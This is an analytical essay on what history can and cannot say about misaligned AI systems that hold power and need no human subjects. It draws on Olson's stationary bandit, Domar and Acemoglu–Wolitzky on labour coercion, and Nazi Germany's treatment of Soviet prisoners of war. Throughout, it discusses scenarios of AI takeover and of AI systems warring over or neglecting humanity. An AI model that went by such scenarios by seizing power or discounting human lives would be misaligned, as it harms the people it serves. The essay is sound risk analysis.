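# What the history of empires and rival states can and cannot say about AI powers that need no human subjects

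## What the comparison of empires and rival states assumes

Historians and political scientists have long compared how ordinary people fared under unification, where one power such as an empire controls a whole territory, and under rivalry, where several independent powers share it, arm against each other and sometimes fight. Some writers on the risks of artificial intelligence now ask a similar question about misaligned AI systems, which pursue goals that their makers did not intend and that do not include human welfare. If several such systems held power, would people fare worse when the systems fought each other or when they acted together?

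In *The Polarity Problem*, the philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein ask whether one superintelligent system or many would be safer for humanity. They imagine that one system in ten shares human values. If a single system defeats all the others, there is a one in ten chance that it shares those values. If many survive, about a tenth of them will advocate for humanity. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think the second outcome is safer, and add that people might keep some influence as junior members of a coalition, as small states do. But they call this preference tentative, because long wars among the systems could make humanity a "civilian casualty". *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* gives that danger more weight. It treats a catastrophic failure of bargaining between AI systems as a separate existential risk that aligning the systems does not sufficiently address.

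If every system is misaligned, the argument can no longer count on any of them to advocate for people. The coalition then survives only if people bring something to it that the other members want or fear. Small states usually can, by offering a harbour, a vote or some troops. So much depends on what people are worth to the powers above them, and most of the historical record comes from rulers to whom people were worth a lot.

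### The case for each side

Edward Gibbon made both halves of the historical case in one chapter of *The Decline and Fall of the Roman Empire* (1776; Project Gutenberg text). He thought that anyone asked when the human race was happiest would name the years from the death of Domitian to the accession of Commodus, AD 96 to 180, when a run of capable emperors held the armies in check. Part of the benefit came from the empire's size. Numa, an early king of Rome, could stop a few neighbouring villages from plundering each other's harvests, while Antoninus Pius kept order over most of the world that Romans knew. A ruler with no neighbour to fear can also plan for the long term, because no rival will seize a canal or a granary before it has brought decades of benefit.

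But this happiness depended on the character of one man. Gibbon wrote that the senate and the laws could display an emperor's virtues but never correct his vices. An enemy of a bad emperor had nowhere to go, because the empire was surrounded by ocean, desert, hostile tribes, and dependent kings who would gladly hand a fugitive back. In the divided Europe of Gibbon's day, a fugitive could cross a border and find "a secure refuge, a new fortune adequate to his merit". A tyrant there also had to reckon with his enemies and with the censure of other princes.

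Gibbon's fugitives are senators and other people important enough for an emperor to hate. Their experience doesn't show whether an Egyptian farmer felt the empire as a prison. *Unified China and Divided Europe* (Ko, Koyama and Sng, 2018) makes a comparison that includes ordinary people. It argues that centralization gave China lower taxes than Europe and faster population growth in peacetime, partly because a single empire avoided wasteful competition between states, but also left China more vulnerable to occasional population shocks. Population growth is a rough measure of how people lived, though, and China and Europe differed in more than their number of rulers. China faced one severe threat of invasion from one direction, while Europe faced smaller threats from several.

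Rival states tax heavily and conscript men to match each other's armies, but they may also have to compete for people. After Louis XIV of France stopped tolerating the Huguenots, who were French Calvinists, the Elector of Brandenburg invited them in October 1685 to settle in his lands. German History Intersections' *The Edict of Potsdam* prints his offer in full. His agents in Amsterdam, Frankfurt and Cologne would arrange the journey. Settlers would receive ruined houses in freehold, with free timber and lime for repairs. They would pay no taxes except the ordinary excise for six years, or for ten if they built on empty plots. The Thirty Years War had emptied parts of his lands, and he wanted people to farm them and set up workshops.

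According to German History in Documents and Images' *Edict of Potsdam*, only 20,000 of the roughly half a million exiles accepted the offer, and most of the others preferred lands further west. The Elector was one of several rulers competing for them, as the argument for rivalry would predict. That argument fits less well with the fact that the persecutor was also a king with rivals, whose censure did not stop him.

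### What both halves take for granted

In both empires and rival states, the ruler loses something when subjects die, flee or refuse to cooperate. An emperor profits from peace in the provinces because living farmers pay taxes. This is the basis of what economists call the stationary bandit argument. A rival prince profits from refugees. Gibbon's fugitive finds a fortune adequate to his merit, so some foreign court must have had a use for him. Gibbon does not say what happened to exiles with nothing to offer.

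*Encouragement of Immigration*, a chapter of an ancient Chinese handbook of statecraft from the state of Qin, advises the ruler to attract people from neighbouring Jin with fields, houses and three generations' exemption from taxes. The other passage that the Chinese Text Project gives says newcomers need hear nothing of military affairs. The aim is to create "a million workers". The handbook carries the name of the minister Shang Yang, but one scholar, Tong Weimin, dates the chapter 78 years after him, according to the encyclopedia article *The Book of Lord Shang*. Because the chapter is advice, it shows how a counsellor reasoned about people, but not whether any migrants received the fields.

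The assumption appears even in definitions of the state. The economist Heldring (2025), in *Historical Government*, quotes the anthropologist Robert Carneiro, who defines a state as having a central government with the power to "draft men for war or work", collect taxes and enforce laws. Little of that definition would apply without people. Heldring also sorts theories of the state's origins into two clusters. In one, the powerful set up the state to expropriate the weak, who must have something worth taking. In the other, the state exists to solve problems that individuals cannot solve alone. Both depend on people, so neither explains much about a power to which the people on its territory make no difference.

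None of this made rulers kind. As Heldring notes, governments expropriate their own citizens and sometimes commit genocide. A ruler's need for people is a reason to keep them alive and working, but also a reason to stop them from leaving.

A power needs no subjects if its income, armed force and administration would be the same next year even if all its subjects died, left or stopped obeying. This is a limiting case that no human ruler has fully reached. Many rulers have had an unneeded population, meaning people whose taxes, work, service and obedience the ruler did not want. (The term describes the ruler's interest, not the people's worth.) But those rulers still relied on other people as soldiers, clerks and supporters, who had their own sympathies and could object. What happened to an unneeded population therefore depended partly on what the needed people would tolerate, and a power made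 up entirely of AI systems might have no such people.

In the limiting case, where rulers need no human subjects, both sides of the old comparison change. Rival states stop bidding for people, because a prince with no use for weavers has no reason to offer them tax holidays. They also stop imposing conscription, forced labour and war taxes, which were among the strongest objections to rivalry. They can still fight, with all the damage that causes. An empire may still keep internal peace, but people still have nowhere to flee, and the ruler no longer needs to keep them fed for the sake of revenue. The empire also still plans for the long term, whatever its aims are. It would therefore be a mistake to remove only the bidding from the comparison and conclude that unification is better.

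### Five reasons for treating people well or badly

Need is only one of the reasons a power spares or harms people. A landlord's dealings with a tenant illustrate five of these reasons on a small scale.

**Need** is what a power gains from people's taxes, work, military service or obedience. For example, a landlord fixes the roof because he wants the rent, but he may also make it hard for the tenant to move out.

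**Threat** is people's ability to harm a power, rebel against it or press a claim on what it holds. For example, a tenant who knows the law can take her landlord to court. That ability might lead the landlord to mend her boiler or to evict her before she finds a lawyer, and it is hard to tell in advance which.

**Wanted resources** are land, food, energy or materials that people occupy or consume and that a power wants for itself. Similarly, a landlord who wants a flat for his daughter has a reason to evict even a tenant who pays on time and has never complained, because she is living in it.

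**Exposure** is the chance that people come to harm as a side effect of what a power does for other reasons. For example, a landlord guts the floor above a tenant and she breathes in the dust, though he has nothing against her and gains nothing from harming her.

**Regard** is a power's willingness to give something up for people's sake and get nothing in return. For example, a landlord shows regard by letting an elderly tenant stay at the old rent even though someone else would pay twice as much.

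Several of these usually operate at once, as in the Potsdam edict. In it the Elector expresses "righteous sympathy" for fellow Protestants and tells Roman Catholics to expect no such favour. Need alone would not explain the exclusion, since Catholic weavers were as useful as Calvinist ones. But few French Catholics had a reason to leave in 1685, so he probably lost few settlers by turning them away. The edict fits a ruler with some regard for a particular group and a strong need for settlers, but it cannot show how much he would have done for the Huguenots if his towns had been full.

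Even if powers no longer need people, the number of powers might still affect whether people are treated with regard. With many independent powers, there are more chances that one of them cares about people and is able to accommodate them. But there is also more competition, which can put a power that cares for people at a disadvantage. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggests that a slight motive to keep people alive could be enough for an AI system free of such pressure, but could fail if several systems were in an industrial race, could not coordinate, and would each give up a substantial fraction of their resources by sparing anyone. So rivalry could raise the odds that some power has regard for people but lower the odds that it acts on that regard. The comparison of empires and rival states, as historians usually make it, does not settle which effect is larger.

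### Useless, powerless and in the way

Talk of people becoming "useless" to AI systems tends to run together conditions that call for different evidence.

| Condition | Meaning | Evidence that bears on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Useless | The power gains little or nothing from the people | Treatment before and after their usefulness fell, where their strength and their land stayed about the same |
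| Powerless | The people can do the power little or no harm | Treatment before and after they gained or lost arms, allies, votes or legal standing |
| In the way | The people occupy or consume something the power wants | Treatment before and after the power came to want it |

How useful people are, how much power they have, and whether they are in the way are separate questions. Plantation slaves were useful but had almost no power, while pensioners do little paid work but have many votes. A farming village above a coal seam may pay its taxes and still be in the way of mining. If a government drives out people who did no work for it and lived on a goldfield, that is poor evidence that it expelled them for being useless, because the gold might explain all of it.

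*But why would the AI kill us?* sets out to explain why an AI that was truly indifferent to humanity would destroy all life that began on Earth. Indifference alone kills nobody, so the argument also depends on people using something the AI wants or being too close to something it does. Historical cases of neglect, where a power had no use for people and did not want their land, therefore test a different claim from cases of dispossession.

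### Which cases count, and how the choice can go wrong

Two kinds of historical case can help: populations that a power did not need, and populations whose usefulness changed while other things stayed much the same. The second kind is better evidence but harder to find. A state that strikes oil and stops relying on taxes still has the same people, religion and borders, so a change in how it treats its people may result from needing them less. But usefulness seldom changes alone. A weapon that lets a ruler manage with fewer soldiers also leaves the men he dismisses less able to fight him, so his need for them and the threat they pose both fall.

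This rule excludes some of the best-known examples. The Spanish conquest of Mexico shows how a small force can bring down a large state, but it is a weak guide to how unneeded people are treated, because the conquerors wanted native labour and tribute.

The larger danger is picking cases to fit a conclusion. Anyone who looks for people whom rulers did not need will find the massacres first. Gibbon remarked that the peaceful reign of Antoninus left few materials for history, which he called "little more than the register of the crimes, follies, and misfortunes of mankind". Historians have little to write about a village that every ruler left alone for two centuries because none wanted anything from it. Perpetrators also often describe their victims as useless, and a historian who takes their word for it has selected the case by its outcome.

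The partial remedy is to establish from budgets, tax registers and labour rolls whether rulers needed a people before looking at how that people fared, and to search as hard for unneeded people who lived well as for those who died. This will not produce a probability. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) gathered reference classes for AI catastrophe, sets of past events similar enough to start a forecast from, but granted that superhuman AI is "in a real sense unprecedented". The cases can show whether a particular reason influenced human rulers when the others were weak or absent. Even that is hard to establish. Scholars have studied the origins of the state for far longer, and Heldring still concludes that the field needs more tests of mechanisms.

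## Why rulers who lived off their subjects had reasons to spare and to coerce them

*Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (Olson, 1993) begins with a villager in southern Italy who thought monarchy was the best form of government. He reasoned that a king owns his country and so repairs what is wrong with it, just as a homeowner fixes bad wiring. This conflicted with Olson's democratic convictions, but he could not deny that a king had such an incentive. The same puzzle appeared in China in the 1920s, when warlords controlled much of the country and taxed it heavily. One of them, Feng Yu-hsiang, used his army to suppress bandits and defeated a large roving band led by a man called White Wolf. Most people in Feng's territory apparently preferred him to the bandits, even though he stayed and robbed them every year, while the bandits soon moved on.

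Olson explains the preference in steps. A raider who is about to leave takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves behind will go to the next raider. Villagers who expect raiders grow little, so there is soon little to steal. Now suppose one bandit seizes the territory, keeps the others out, and takes only a regular share of the harvest. The villagers keep the rest, so they have a reason to plant and build, and his share of a large harvest is worth more than all of a small one. He also loses revenue whenever someone kills or maims a farmer, so he forbids it. Olson calls this second kind of thief a stationary bandit. He compares him to a rancher who waters and guards his cattle, where a roving bandit is more like a wolf. (Ranchers do not keep cattle for the cattle's sake, of course.)

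How well a ruler looks after his country depends on his share of its income. If he receives a third of any increase, he will spend another unit on dykes or patrols only if it raises the country's income by at least three units, since otherwise he doesn't get his money back. He will also raise taxes until the last unit he collects costs the country three. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, formalized the argument and proved that a ruling majority that also earns income in the market takes less than an autocrat would. In Olson's example, the majority earns a third of the country's income. When the last dollar of tax costs the country three dollars, the autocrat loses one dollar of revenue and breaks even, while the majority also loses a dollar of its own earnings.

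In general, a ruler who receives a share s of the country's income has no financial reason to stop causing damage until it reaches 1/s times what he gains from it. Olson applies this to a lobby that represents one per cent of a country's income, which has no reason to stop until the damage is a hundred times its gains. He does not extend the argument to a share of zero, but the same arithmetic implies that a power with no share has no financial reason to stop, however much it damages people's output.

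### Secure and insecure rulers

A ruler's share matters only as long as he expects to collect it. Olson points out that a ruler who considers only the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. If he has no reason to consider the future, he behaves like a roving bandit again. Subjects therefore had good reason to mean it when they said "long live the king". In *Proprietary Public Finance*, Skaperdas (2011) notes that McGuire and Olson's model is static and doesn't formalize this argument about time. He credits an earlier model by Grossman and Noh with doing so. In that model, a ruler who taxes too much shortens his own reign by making a successful revolt more likely.

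The revenue a ruler loses by plundering his subjects depends on both his share of their output and how long he is secure in power. Suppose he takes 30% of their output, and one act of plunder, such as seizing all their oxen, would cut that output by 100 units in every later year. (These numbers are invented for illustration and are not Olson's.) A ruler who is secure for 20 years would lose 0.3 × 100 × 20 = 600 units of revenue, and one who is secure for 2 years would lose 60. This ignores discounting, which counts later income for less. A ruler who takes none of his subjects' output would lose no revenue in either case.

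| Ruler's share of output | Loss if secure for 20 years | Loss if secure for 2 years | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 600 | 60 | 540 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 180 |
| 5% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose also that taking the oxen would bring the ruler 150 units at once. With a 30% share, the secure ruler leaves them alone and the insecure ruler takes them. With a 5% share, both take them. The secure ruler stops sparing the oxen when his share falls below 7.5%, so subjects can lose this protection while he still gets some income from them.

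The argument that an emperor without strong neighbours can plan for decades rests on the first row of the table. Unification removes only one cause of short horizons, however, because emperors also fall to their own generals and relatives. Olson argues that absolute rule is especially prone to succession crises, because anyone strong enough to install the next ruler could also remove the present one. Any difference in security affects subjects' treatment through the share that the ruler takes, so the contrast between a secure empire and insecure rivals shrinks as that share falls and disappears when it reaches zero.

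A secure ruler may also leave his subjects no better off than bandits did. Skaperdas models a population in anarchy, where half the people farm, the other half rob them, and everyone ends up with 0.25 units. A single ruler then hires a fifth of the population as guards and stops the robbery. Output rises to 0.4 units per head, but the ruler takes the whole increase, so farmers and guards still get 0.25 each. In a variant where the ruler is better at extracting than the bandits were, a farmer gets only about 0.15. When several rulers compete for the same farmers, they use up the gains from order by fighting one another.

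In *Politics and Economics in Weak and Strong States*, Acemoglu (2005) likewise finds that a ruler whose state is too strong taxes so heavily that he stifles economic activity. So under the stationary bandit argument, a ruler has a reason to keep people alive and producing, but much less reason to keep them comfortable.

### Why scarce workers could lose their freedom

*The Causes of Slavery* (Domar 1969) uses Russia to show how a state's need for people could lead to serfdom. Russian peasants were free to move before 1550, but a hundred years later they were serfs.

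Domar starts with a country that has plenty of good land for anyone to farm. Nobody will accept less from a landowner than he could grow on his own farm, and a landowner who pays that much has nothing left over. Suppose the government then gives all the land to a class of landowners who do no farm work. Peasants now have to work for one of them, but workers are still scarce, so the landowners compete for them and wages stay close to what a worker produces. The competition stops only when the government also forbids peasants to move. A landowner can then take most of what a peasant produces beyond what the peasant needs to survive. Domar concludes that free land, free peasants and non-working landowners cannot all exist together, although any two of them can.

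The Russian state wanted such landowners because it was often at war. It fought Poland-Lithuania and Sweden in 50 of the 103 years from 1492 to 1595 and could not pay for the soldiers it needed out of taxes, so it gave land to men who owed it military service and expected peasants to support them. But from 1552 its conquests along the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the centre of the country to escape high taxes, Crimean raids and the oppression of Ivan the Terrible. The great magnates also lured peasants away from the serving men with privileges and protection, so the magnates favoured free movement and the serving men opposed it. The peasants lost their only influential allies when the magnates lost power.

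Rivalry therefore both helped and harmed peasants. They got better terms when landowners competed with each other, but competition between states created the class of landowners who wanted to bind them to the land.

The Black Death reached Europe in the 1340s and killed so many people that workers became scarce and land plentiful, yet serfdom did not return to England. Domar admits that his hypothesis is of little value there. He suggests that English landowners were too divided to push for serfdom, because those who had lost the most peasants wanted the survivors to be free to move.

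### Two effects of scarce labour

In *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011) built a model in which scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. An employer meets a worker and decides how much to spend on coercion. They call this spending "guns", but it also covers guards, confiscated identity papers and courts that favour employers. He offers to pay her if the work succeeds and threatens to punish her if it fails. She can refuse and escape, in which case she gets what she could obtain from another employer or ruler (her outside option), minus the harm the guns do to her as she leaves. If she stays, she chooses how hard to work, and harder work makes success more likely.

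Coercion saves the employer money because a worker with a worse way out will accept a lower wage. But he pays that wage only when the work succeeds. If he wants little effort from her, he seldom pays and has little to save. If he wants a lot, he pays often, and each extra gun saves him more. Let a be the chance of success, which rises with effort, and let g be the amount of coercion, which costs him ηχ(g). He adds coercion until the cost of a little more equals the expected saving:

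ηχ′(g) = a

So more effort always goes with more coercion. It also follows that a coerced worker is better off with a less productive employer, because a more productive one gains more from her effort and uses more force to get it cheaply.

Scarce labour changes the employer's calculation in two ways. First, fewer workers produce less, which raises the price of grain or sugar. Each worker's effort is then worth more to the employer, so he uses more coercion. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call this the labour demand effect, and it matches Domar's reasoning.

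But towns and free farms are short of workers too, so they pay more. This better outside option makes the worker more expensive to keep, so the employer settles for less effort. He then pays wages less often, so coercion saves him less (the outside option effect).

Labor scarcity increases coercion if it raises the value of a worker's output by more than it raises her outside option. Let Q be average output per worker, L the number of workers, P the price of output and ũ the wage outside the coercive sector. A small fall in L increases coercion if QP′(QL) < ũ′(L), and reduces it if the inequality is reversed. Both sides are negative because more workers lower both the price and the outside wage.

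Acemoglu and Wolitzky use this to explain why western and eastern Europe diverged. In the west, survivors of the Black Death could leave for the towns. Historians who criticize Domar say survivors could also take over vacant farms, according to *Labour scarcity and labour coercion*, a VoxEU article on serfdom in Bohemia. In eastern Europe, towns were few and weak, and later falls in population coincided with strong western demand for the region's crops. Landowners there bound their peasants more tightly, in what historians call the second serfdom.

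This account is plausible, but it was fitted to a contrast that historians already knew. Direct tests came late, and *Contagious Coercion* (2023), which studies plagues in the Baltic, claims to be the first work to test whether scarce labour causes forced labour. It uses the fact that plague deaths varied greatly between places with the same institutions.

### Where a runaway could go

A border helps a fugitive only if there is something better on the other side. Acemoglu and Wolitzky include this in their model. A runaway has a chance γ of meeting another coercive employer, and the average level of coercion is G. Her outside option is then

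ū = ũ − (γ / (1 − γ)) × G

Suppose, with invented numbers again, that the free wage is worth 10 and the average level of coercion is 4. If every runaway reaches a free employer, a worker's outside option is 10. If half of runaways meet another coercive employer first, it falls to 6. If three quarters do, it falls to −2, and she may be better off staying.

The Huguenots had several rulers competing for them, so they were close to the first case. A Russian peasant who fled west was closer to the last. Poland-Lithuania was Russia's rival and often its enemy, but according to Domar it had enserfed its own peasants by the end of the sixteenth century, so it did not offer Russian peasants a way out of serfdom. Russian landowners even tried to use the rival state to hold their peasants. In 1610 and 1611, when leaders of the gentry were negotiating with the Polish king to put his son on the throne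 in Moscow, they demanded a provision that forbade peasants to move.

An empire can keep its subjects from escaping without help from other rulers. The late Roman Empire responded to a shortage of labour by tying more and more of its rural population to the land, according to Georg Ostrogorsky, a historian of Byzantium whom Domar quotes. A fugitive who could not leave the empire would have faced the same rule in the next province.

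Rivalry gives people better alternatives to their current ruler when independent powers want them as subjects and some offer better terms than others. A peasant has little more choice among ten states than under one if all ten practise serfdom.

### A power with nothing to collect

A ruler who takes no share of people's output loses no revenue when they die or flee. An employer who wants no effort from people can't save on wages by forcing them to work, so he has no reason to pay for guns. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume throughout that effort is worth buying, so this second point is an inference from their model. A power that doesn't need people therefore lacks one motive to protect them, and also one motive to enslave them, tax them or stop them from leaving.

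These two losses need not cancel out. Sugar planters enslaved people because they needed labour, so a slave on a plantation would have gained if nobody had ever wanted his work. The warlord Feng's army kept White Wolf away from the farmers in his territory because Feng needed their taxes. Without that need, a farmer there would have lost his protection against dangers that came from someone else.

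Olson argues that hunter-gatherers had little or no reason to subjugate another tribe or keep slaves, because a captive could not produce enough beyond his own food to justify the effort of guarding him. If he is right, they did not keep slaves because they had little use for them. But he does not say what happened to defeated enemies, and a band with no use for a captive could let him go, adopt him or kill him.

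Domar describes a different way for slavery to lose its purpose. As a population grows, wages fall until a free worker costs little more than a slave, and owning people becomes "pointless". Workers become free, he writes, "provided they stay poor". Landowners still lived off the rents and harvests these workers produced, so they needed the workers as a group but could replace any one of them. In the limiting case, landowners would not need the rents either.

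Sheep farming made some English landowners somewhat less dependent on workers. Sheep need a lot of land and few workers, and Domar believes that sheep farming expanded considerably in the sixteenth century, displacing crops and people. A landowner who switched to sheep had less reason to keep ploughmen on his estate, but he still wanted their fields.

### Rulers who plundered anyway

Many rulers harmed the people they lived off. Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) objects that Olson treats the stationary bandit much like a profit-maximizing business, and cites Stalin and Mao as counterexamples. Both needed enormous numbers of workers and soldiers, yet both governed in ways that killed millions of their own people.

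Short-term thinking explains some plunder. Olson himself writes that confiscations, repudiated loans and debased coins are "almost beyond counting", and adds that nobody can fully trust an absolute ruler's promises, because no court can hold him to them. But this does little to explain Stalin, who ruled for decades. Olson's remarks on why rulers want revenue are more helpful. He thinks the main harm autocrats do to society comes from their appetite for military power, prestige and territory, and notes that satisfying the Soviet dictators took a large part of the country's output. A ruler with such aims may sacrifice both money and people he needs.

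War raises a similar difficulty. In *The Investment Theory of Wars*, Wilke observes that under McGuire and Olson's theory a settled ruler should hardly ever find war worthwhile, yet rulers fought often. When he adds war to the model as an option, McGuire and Olson's results hold only in certain circumstances.

The objection weakens the claim that rulers' need for their subjects kept those subjects safe. A ruler who takes nothing from his subjects' output still has no revenue at stake, however well he governs, so the zero in the example stands. But if rulers often ignored a loss of 600 units, then removing that loss takes away less protection than the arithmetic suggests, and some of history's worst rulers would have behaved much the same with no revenue to lose.

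Coercion could also continue after it stopped being profitable, since, as Domar allows, owners might keep slaves for prestige. He notes that in Russian novels of the early nineteenth century, a landowner's standing depended more on how many "souls" (registered male peasants) he owned than on how much land he had. So a human ruler who stops needing people may still keep them in bondage for some time.

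A good test of how much the need for labour restrained rulers from killing people is a group whose usefulness changed quickly under the same ruler. Germany, for example, came to want the labour of Soviet prisoners of war only after huge numbers of them had died. The killings under Stalin and Mao cannot show how much this need restrained rulers, because both men killed people for many reasons at once while their need for labour stayed high.

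## Evidence that being useful protected people

In the summer of 1941 the German leadership had little use for most of the Soviet soldiers its army was capturing, but by the end of that year it badly wanted them as workers. The captors, the prisoners and the war stayed the same, so if need protects people, the prisoners should have become safer after that.

Germany captured about 5.7 million Soviet soldiers during the Second World War, and about 3.3 million of them (57%) died, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Nazi Persecution of Soviet Prisoners of War*. *Wehrmacht and prisoners of war* (Stiftung Sächsische Gedenkstätten) puts the share at about two thirds, and Otto, Keller and Nagel (2014) cite estimates from 2.5 million to about 4 million deaths. Most of the deaths came early. By February 1942, 2 million of the first 3.3 million prisoners had died, according to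 the museum's *The Treatment of Soviet POWs*. Subtracting those figures from the totals gives a rough division into two periods.

| Period | Captured | Died | Deaths per month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| June 1941 to February 1942 | 3.3 million | 2.0 million | about 250,000 |
| February 1942 to May 1945 | 2.4 million | 1.3 million | about 33,000 |

The government's new interest in labour cannot explain the whole fall. By February the weakest prisoners had already died, far fewer men remained in the camps, and the winter was nearly over.

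### Food plans made before the invasion

German officials expected mass starvation before they had taken any Soviet prisoners. At a meeting on 2 May 1941, seven weeks before the invasion, they discussed feeding all the German armed forces from Russia. According to the notes, printed in Harvard Law School's *Memorandum on the economic consequences of the invasion of the Soviet Union* (1941), "many millions of people" would starve if Germany took what it needed. Three weeks later, agricultural planners wrote that "many tens of millions of people" in regions short of grain would "become redundant" and would either die or have to move to Siberia. Prosecutors read this passage aloud at Nuremberg, and the transcript is on the history website PHDN (1945). Historians call these ideas the Hunger Plan.

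The planners called these people "redundant", but they also wanted the grain those people ate. They wrote that feeding the hungry regions from Russia's fertile black-soil zone would leave less for Germany and the rest of Europe. The prisoners were also unneeded and ate food their captors wanted, so their deaths in 1941 cannot show what happens to people who are merely unneeded. The later change of policy is more informative, because food was still scarce when the need for workers rose.

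Historians disagree about how far the Hunger Plan was an agreed policy. Alex Kay argued that senior officials and the armed forces approved mass starvation at the May meeting. Arnold and Lübbers (2007), in *The Meeting of the Staatssekretäre on 2 May 1941 and the Wehrmacht*, reply that the notes record a demand by one man, Herbert Backe of the food ministry, who must have been acting on Hitler's instructions. General Georg Thomas, who ran the armed forces' economic office, wanted to keep Soviet farms and factories working. Arnold and Lübbers also reject the claim that officials deliberately starved prisoners by making no plans to feed them.

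If they are right, the first deaths came closer to neglect than to a plan. That defence is much weaker for the autumn deaths. Camps on the eastern front drastically cut prisoners' rations in October 1941, and the historian Ulrich Herbert, quoted in the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Labor Deployment of Soviet Prisoners of War*, writes that those in charge fully realized many would die as a result.

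The rations had been too small from the start. In August the army set a ration of 2,200 calories a day for prisoners who worked. That was not enough to keep them alive for long, and many prisoners received 700 at most. Some of their bread was made of sugar beet husks and straw flour. In October almost 5,000 prisoners died every day.

### The turn to prisoner labour

It is also unclear when Germany began to want the prisoners' labour. According to the museum, the leadership at first had no plans to bring them to Germany as workers. But Rolf Keller's chapter in *Forced and Slave Labor in Nazi-Dominated Europe* (Hayes, Allen and colleagues, 2004) describes plans from spring 1941 to use more than a million of them there. The labour ministry expected at least 800,000 vacancies even if Germany won quickly and its soldiers came home.

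These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because different parts of the government wanted different things. Hitler and other party leaders expected a short war and feared having "bolshevist agitators" inside Germany. In August, with about 200,000 prisoners already in German camps, Hitler stopped the transports, and the government let only 120,000 work in the country that year. The German economy needed these men while they were starving, but Hitler, who set the policy, did not yet believe it. Being needed could protect them only if the people who decided their treatment knew they were needed.

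By autumn, Germany had not won the quick victory it expected, and its factories were losing workers to the army. On 31 October Hitler ordered the "extensive use" of Soviet prisoners in the war economy and accepted that they would need proper food to work efficiently. Under new rules, prisoners who worked were to get the same rations as other prisoners of war, but only half the meat and fat. Those who could not work would get no meat or fat, which Keller calls "essentially a death sentence" for the sick. The same regime had already begun killing disabled patients. Its need for labour gave it a reason to feed prisoners who could work, partly at the expense of those who could not.

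In December the army high command explained the change in a leaflet for camp commanders and employers. It admitted that almost all the prisoners were severely malnourished, but said it could not raise the ration yet. It told employers to serve the hot meal in two halves, spread the bread over the day, heat the prisoners' quarters and let them dry their clothes, on the grounds that a cold, wet man loses body heat and so wastes food. Work was to start light and get harder as the men recovered. The United States Holocaust Memorial Museum notes that the reasons were economic rather than humanitarian, and that many employers and commanders refused to improve conditions anyway.

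About 400,000 prisoners died in November and December 1941, after the order. That is roughly 6,500 a day, a higher rate than in October. Most of those who reached Germany that autumn were already too weak to work. Bremen received 600 of them on 22 October for construction work. About half were dead by 8 December, when the city decided to send the survivors back.

The Volkswagen factory at Fallersleben did better at first. It gave its first 120 prisoners extra food for a few days before putting them to work and kept feeding them from the canteen, and its managers were satisfied with the results. But later arrivals were in much worse condition, and by February 1942 only 30 of the 835 prisoners the factory had received were working.

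### Who gained from keeping a prisoner alive

Volkswagen's first group shows that prisoners could recover with a modest amount of food. Few employers provided it, partly because nobody who controlled a prisoner's food could count on the full benefit of his work. The army hired him out for a wage, and the employer owed that wage however little he produced. Starved men produced very little, which made them look hardly worth feeding. At a marshland site near Diepholz, Soviet prisoners did 10% to 20% of the work that French prisoners had done there before them. The Hermann Göring steelworks at Salzgitter complained that ten Soviet prisoners could not load a wagon that two French prisoners could load in a shift, and it refused for months to pay the full wage. The camp commandant replied that the steelworks should feed them properly.

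An employer with a borrowed prisoner was in much the same position as Olson's roving bandit, because he might not have the man next month.

An employer's demand for prisoners was also a poor guide to what their work was worth. Peter Hayes, who opens the volume in which Keller writes, points out that forced labour often did not pay for itself. The builders of the Nuremberg congress hall calculated in 1941 that moving stone with prisoners cost more than moving it with free German workers. Hayes thinks that firms such as IG Farben took forced labourers partly to protect their monopolies, by showing the regime that they were doing everything possible to meet its production goals. A firm with that motive needs to have forced labourers, but does not necessarily need to keep them healthy.

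### How much the change helped

Germany had brought about 500,000 Soviet prisoners into the country by the end of 1941, and according to Keller the only reason was to relieve the labour shortage. Between 220,000 and 250,000 of them, or 44% to 50%, died by the spring. The overall figures imply that about 62% of the other prisoners captured in that period died. If usefulness explains the whole difference, it saved roughly one in seven of the men brought to Germany. The true effect could be smaller, because the army may have sent stronger men to Germany, and the weakest often died on the way.

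Treatment began to improve in the spring of 1942, when the government lifted its remaining restrictions on Soviet prisoner labour. In February Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, had written that only a few hundred thousand of 3.6 million prisoners were still able to work. The enormous death rate fell, but it rose sharply again in 1943 and 1944 because of starvation and disease, according to the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Forced Labor*. The Saxon foundation describes mortality as having "stabilised at a high level". The foundation also reports repeated increases in rations, while Keller writes that rations got worse until the end of the war. The sources agree that Soviet prisoners never received as much food as other prisoners.

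If Germany held about a million Soviet prisoners at any one time after February 1942, roughly 3% of them died each month. Over the whole war, 3.6% of British and American prisoners died. So even when Germany wanted their labour, Soviet prisoners were about as likely to die in five weeks as British and American prisoners were in their entire captivity.

Germany was still short of workers when deaths rose a second time, which is hard to explain if the need for labour was enough to protect people. One reason for the rise is that the work itself was deadly. *Soviet prisoners of war*, by the Munich documentation centre nsdoku, attributes more than a million of the later deaths to hard labour. Another reason is that the government had turned to Soviet civilians for labour once it realized it would never again capture so many soldiers. Prisoners with tuberculosis were also of little use to employers,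 and in 1944 the Germans set up special death camps for Soviet prisoners they considered incurable.

Some prisoners gained more by serving as auxiliaries to the German army and the SS. The army released about a million prisoners from the camps for this purpose, but the figures do not show how many of them survived the war.

### Murder during a labour shortage

The SS killed millions of Jews in occupied Poland during 1942, although Germany was desperately short of workers. That same year, Germany began treating Soviet prisoners somewhat better for the sake of their labour, so the regime understood that killing Jews meant losing workers.

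Nazi policy towards Jews took some account of their labour. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had planned an industrial empire with up to 375,000 Soviet prisoners, but received only about 30,000. Of the 10,000 who went to Auschwitz in the autumn of 1941, 945 were alive the following March. On 26 January 1942 Himmler wrote that, as no more Soviet prisoners were coming, he would send 100,000 Jewish men and up to 50,000 Jewish women to the concentration camps instead. The SS then exploited Jewish workers while it carried out the genocide. Many Jews in the ghettos hoped that "labor might mean life", as Paul Shapiro puts it in his foreword to Hayes and colleagues. For some, work did delay death. But Himmler wanted Jewish workers as replacements for prisoners his own side had starved, and he could replace them too.

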